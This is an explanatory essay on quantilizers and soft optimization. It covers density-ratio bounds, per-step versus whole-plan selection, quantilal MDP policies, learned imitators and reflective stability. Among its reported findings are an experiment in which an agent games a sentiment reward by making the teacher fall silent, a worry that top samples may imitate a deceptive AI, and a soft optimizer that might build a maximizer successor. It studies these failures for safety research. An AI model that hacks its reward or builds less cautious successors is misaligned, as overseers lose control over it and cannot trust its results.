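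| Rule | Gain in score, in standard deviations | Largest density ratio | Worst overrating if it averages ε under γ | Worst overrating if the root-mean-square error is ε | Worst overrating if errors are normal with standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of whole days | 2.7 | 100 | 100ε | 10ε | 3σ |
| Top 1% at each of 100 decisions | 27 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ε | 10¹⁰⁰ε | 30σ |
| Top 95.5% at each of 100 decisions | 1.0 | 100 | 100ε | 10ε | 3σ |

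In the second row, the limits on average error and squared error guarantee nothing, because the density ratio and 1 + χ² both multiply across choices. The bound in the last column grows much more slowly because KL divergence adds across choices, rising from 4.6 to 460. But this bound depends on the day's error following a normal distribution out to about 30 standard deviations, and no firm has records of such days.

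In the third row, the agent treats each decision separately and still keeps the day's ratio at 100. It can discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each decision, and it gains about a third as much as it would by choosing among whole days.

An agent that knows the error distribution doesn't use density ratios. If true utilities and errors are independent across steps and add up, it can take the option with the highest expected true utility at every step, however many steps there are. But if the effects of its decisions depend on each other, it needs to know the expected true utility of whole days, and the firm has measured only ordinary days.

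### When costs add up

MIRI noted that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor addressed this by assuming that costs are independent across steps, so the day's cost is the sum of 100 costs, each depending only on its own decision.

1. Each decision's average cost is then at most 1/q times its average under γ.
2. Averages add up, so the day's average cost is also at most 1/q times its average under γ.

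With q at 1%, the day's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary day. The factor of 10²⁰⁰ does not apply, because no harm can depend on a combination of decisions.

Many real costs depend on how separate choices combine. Suppose dispatchers send each of 100 drivers on a short cut through a village 1% of the time, and the village is blocked if at least ten vans use it on the same day. If the dispatchers choose independently for each driver, they will block the village about once in 13 million days. A 1% quantilizer that chooses a whole day's routes together would block it at most once in 130,000 days. But if the short cut is the top-scoring 1% of every driver's options, an agent that quantilizes each driver's route separately will send all 100 vans through the village every day.

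### Sampling a plan piece by piece

Gillen proposed in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that the agent first define a policy distribution over whole plans, then factor it and sample one piece at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. This looks like quantilizing each action when costs are independent and quantilizing over combinations of actions when they aren't, so the agent doesn't need Taylor's condition.

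Suppose dispatchers make two decisions a day and take the fast option 10% of the time at each. They make two fast choices on 1% of days and exactly one on 18%. A 19% quantilizer over whole days therefore samples from the days with at least one fast choice. If it makes the decisions one at a time, it takes the fast option first 53% of the time. When it does, it takes the fast option again only 10% of the time, as the dispatchers would. When it doesn't, its second choice is always fast. It makes two fast choices on about 5% of days, while quantilizing each decision separately at 19% would do so on 28%.

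A commenter objected that exact factorizations of this kind are rare. In principle, any distribution over plans can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities, but to calculate them the agent must know how every possible continuation would score, which is the work it was trying to avoid. Gillen replied that approximate factorizations should be easy to find. He hoped to prove that some of them barely change q, but had not yet worked on this. Small errors compound, so if the agent can overstate each of 100 conditional probabilities by 5%, the ratio for the whole day can be 130 times too high. Gillen also suggested correcting an approximate sampler by rejecting some of its finished plans, since the correct probability of a finished plan is easy to compute.

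### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy adapted quantilizing to finite Markov decision processes in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) and an earlier companion post. These models have a limited number of states, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The proxy is a reward for each state, and later rewards count for less. The unknown cost has the same form, with a penalty for each state, and designers know only that it averages at most ε over the states that a reference policy visits.

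Taylor's proof then works with occupancy measures in place of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy of state s, written z(s), is the share of time it spends in that state, with later time counting for less. The guarantee is the policy's average reward minus ε times the largest ratio, across all states, of its z(s) to the reference policy's. If the dispatchers' vans spend 2% of their time on the ring road and a policy keeps them there for 40%, the ratio for that state is 20, whether the day has ten decisions or a thousand.

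The policy with the best guarantee generally doesn't sample from a top fraction of states, because an agent can't reach good states without passing through others. The policy may need to randomize, but its choices need to depend only on the current state if the discount per step is constant. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly, and in polynomial time, so this isn't a much harder kind of problem than ordinary optimization.

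The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be huge. A penalty for blocking a village works only if the state records how many vans have driven through it. With 100 vans and 20 villages, that record alone has about 10⁴⁰ possible values. The agent also needs to know how the world responds to its actions. Kosoy left the problem of learning this to future work.

### Tasks outside ordinary behaviour

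Even a perfect method for sampling whole plans can only select plans that γ could produce. The commenter who distinguished actions from policies thought a high percentile was fine for stacking blocks, but not for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. People don't ordinarily do these things, so an agent restricted to likely behaviour won't do them either. If one in a trillion plans sampled from γ leads to a cure, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹² to find one reliably, and its bound on expected harm then allows up to a trillion times γ's average.

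A chain of moderately selective steps can reach such results because it goes so far beyond γ. The same commenter suggested that moderation at each step might still have some benefit that nobody understands yet. This isn't guaranteed, but Taylor's condition supports it where people can check each step and the costs are additive.

Another suggestion was to change γ itself by training a model on its own better outputs, so that its standard for good biology research gradually rises. This also applies one percentile cut on top of another. If each round kept the top 5% and trained a perfect copy, ten rounds would raise the density ratio to about 10¹³. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) had raised the underlying problem that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. In response to the suggestion, Jermyn said that gradual change didn't reassure him much,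 since there could be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous model.

### What each bit of selection costs

One can measure selection in bits, as log₂(1/q). A 1% quantilizer has 6.6 bits, and each further bit halves q.

Jermyn considered approximating a quantilizer by using best-of-n on a generative model trained on human behaviour. This takes roughly 1/q samples, so each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of samples. Ten bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. He thought developers would probably do better to use the computation for a larger model. One reader answered that developers could train a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid repeating the sampling every time.

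Working step by step is also appealing because it takes far fewer samples. Choosing the best of 100 options at each of 100 steps takes 10,000 samples, while finding a comparable sequence by sampling whole days would take around 10²⁰⁰. But the step-by-step method gets its 664 bits by giving up the guarantee for whole days.

Jermyn also worried that, although a single sample may imitate a capable biologist, the highest-scoring of very many samples might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Such a sample is unlikely under the model, and it needn't resemble anything a person would do.

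A 2021 post in LessWrong's *Quantilization* collection argues that, ignoring a constant number of bits, a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits.

1. Use a fixed random-number generator to list strategies drawn from γ. One of the first few hundred is almost certainly in the top 1%. A maximizer can name that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about 6.6 bits plus a constant.
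2. Suppose γ favours strategies with short descriptions, so that the best n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, again up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q at that level then scores at least as well as the limited maximizer.

The critic concluded that quantilizers are a failure, since MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and was not satisfied with that approach. But the argument compares proxy scores, not harm. Its second half also assumes that γ favours short descriptions, which human behaviour may not do. For example, "Build a powerful optimizer" is a short instruction, but hardly any dispatcher would carry it out. The argument is more worrying if γ is a learned model that does favour short descriptions.

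### When γ is a learned imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learned model of a trusted person can be a poor anchor in new situations. Part of the problem is that an agent can stay close to the model, and the model can be close to the person, while the agent is still far from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the model gives it a 1% chance, and the agent presses it 1% of the time. The model fits the person well and the agent matches the model exactly, but the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

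Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof uses twin hypotheses, as Cohen and Hutter's did for their pessimistic agent, but here the twins make the agent less safe.

1. Take any hypothesis about the person. Its twin makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then acts to get a nearly maximal proxy score.
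2. The twin's program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the proxy, the score to aim for and a search for a policy. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the data can't favour one over the other.
4. After the event, the imitator gives nearly maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent can switch to that behaviour for about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it then continues.

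The same inequality limits the density ratio to about 2^Δ, so a quantilizer's cap doesn't rule out the switch if 1/q is larger than 2^Δ. A 1% quantilizer over whole sequences has only 6.6 bits, which is probably far too few for the switch. An agent that quantilizes each of 100 steps separately has up to 664 bits in total, but at most 6.6 at any one step.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit.

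#### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also played the student and served as γ. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

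With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so further silences used little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

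A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they inferred that the agent was further from real people than from the model. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent. Designers should therefore limit the total divergence over a whole episode, because a small average divergence per token can still allow a permanent change in behaviour.

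The experiment covers one task and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test whether maximizing strategies are simple enough for an agent to do the same with them, and the researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

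#### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis the person presses the button 2% of the time and waits 98% of the time, and under another the person always waits. The imitator never presses the button, waits 98% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 2%.

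If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person. Likewise, a quantilizer that takes each action with at most 1/q times the imitator's probability also stays within 1/q times the person's, provided it asks for help when too little probability is left.

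The probability of asking for help approaches zero over time, since the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. But the ideal imitator cannot be computed. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important hypotheses.

### Would a soft optimizer build a maximizer?

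An agent that makes many choices could also use one of them to change how it makes the rest. According to the reference entry *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer isn't reflectively stable in its satisficing, because it may accept a maximizer as a successor.

MIRI argued that quantilizers can avoid this problem, because building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the probability of building one under γ is one in a million, a 1% quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

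This protection applies to whole policies. Suppose building a maximizer takes five steps, such as renting a server and installing some software, and dispatchers take each step 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The probability that they take all five is 10⁻¹⁰, and a 1% quantilizer over whole policies could raise it to at most 10⁻⁸. An agent that quantilizes each step separately could take all five every time. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer. His best guess at a remedy in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* was to penalize policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer is expected to gain.

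#### A reason to keep randomizing

A more general objection to randomizing is that an agent that maximizes the average of a single utility function never gains by mixing in a worse action, so a capable one would rewrite itself to stop randomizing. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, by Alex Appel, answers that an agent can instead apply maximin to a set of utility functions, which Appel calls an infrafunction. If the set contains every function whose average distance from U under γ is at most ε, the best policy is again a quantilizer, so the agent's own goal favours randomizing and the agent has no reason to stop.

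Appel also proves that an agent can update its infrafunction as it learns without ever preferring to have switched to another goal. The update must account for what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

Suppose there are two candidate goals, and the roads are equally likely to be dry or wet. On dry roads, the only plan is worth 10 under the first goal and 0 under the second. On wet roads, the agent can choose that plan or its reverse, which is worth 0 under the first goal and 10 under the second. An agent that considers only the wet case tosses a coin, and averages 7.5 overall under the first goal and 2.5 under the second. An agent that also accounts for the dry case chooses the reverse plan when the roads are wet and averages 5 under both goals, which doubles its worst-case average.

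One commenter welcomed the framework but thought its assumed limit on the error hid most of the difficulty. If that limit holds, an ordinary quantilizer over whole policies is already partly protected, because a policy that builds a harmful successor with a high proxy score must be rare under γ, or the average error would exceed the limit. But if ε is 0.001 and the successor is overrated by 1, a policy drawn from γ can build it up to once in 1,000 times, and one drawn from a 1% quantilizer up to once in ten.

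An agent could also keep the same infrafunction and still build a maximizer. The commenter worried about an agent that leaves its own goal alone but carries out a plan that relies on a less cautious helper. Difficult tasks often call for new optimizing systems, and a simple γ may not distinguish plans that create them from those that don't. Plans that create such systems could then make up most of the top-scoring ones.

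Using human behaviour as γ would help because people can't rewrite themselves into maximizers, though they can still build other agents. The commenter also asked how anyone could know that γ was safe without running it. To be 95% sure that γ builds a harmful successor less than once in 10,000 runs, designers would have to watch about 30,000 runs in which γ was free to build one and never did.
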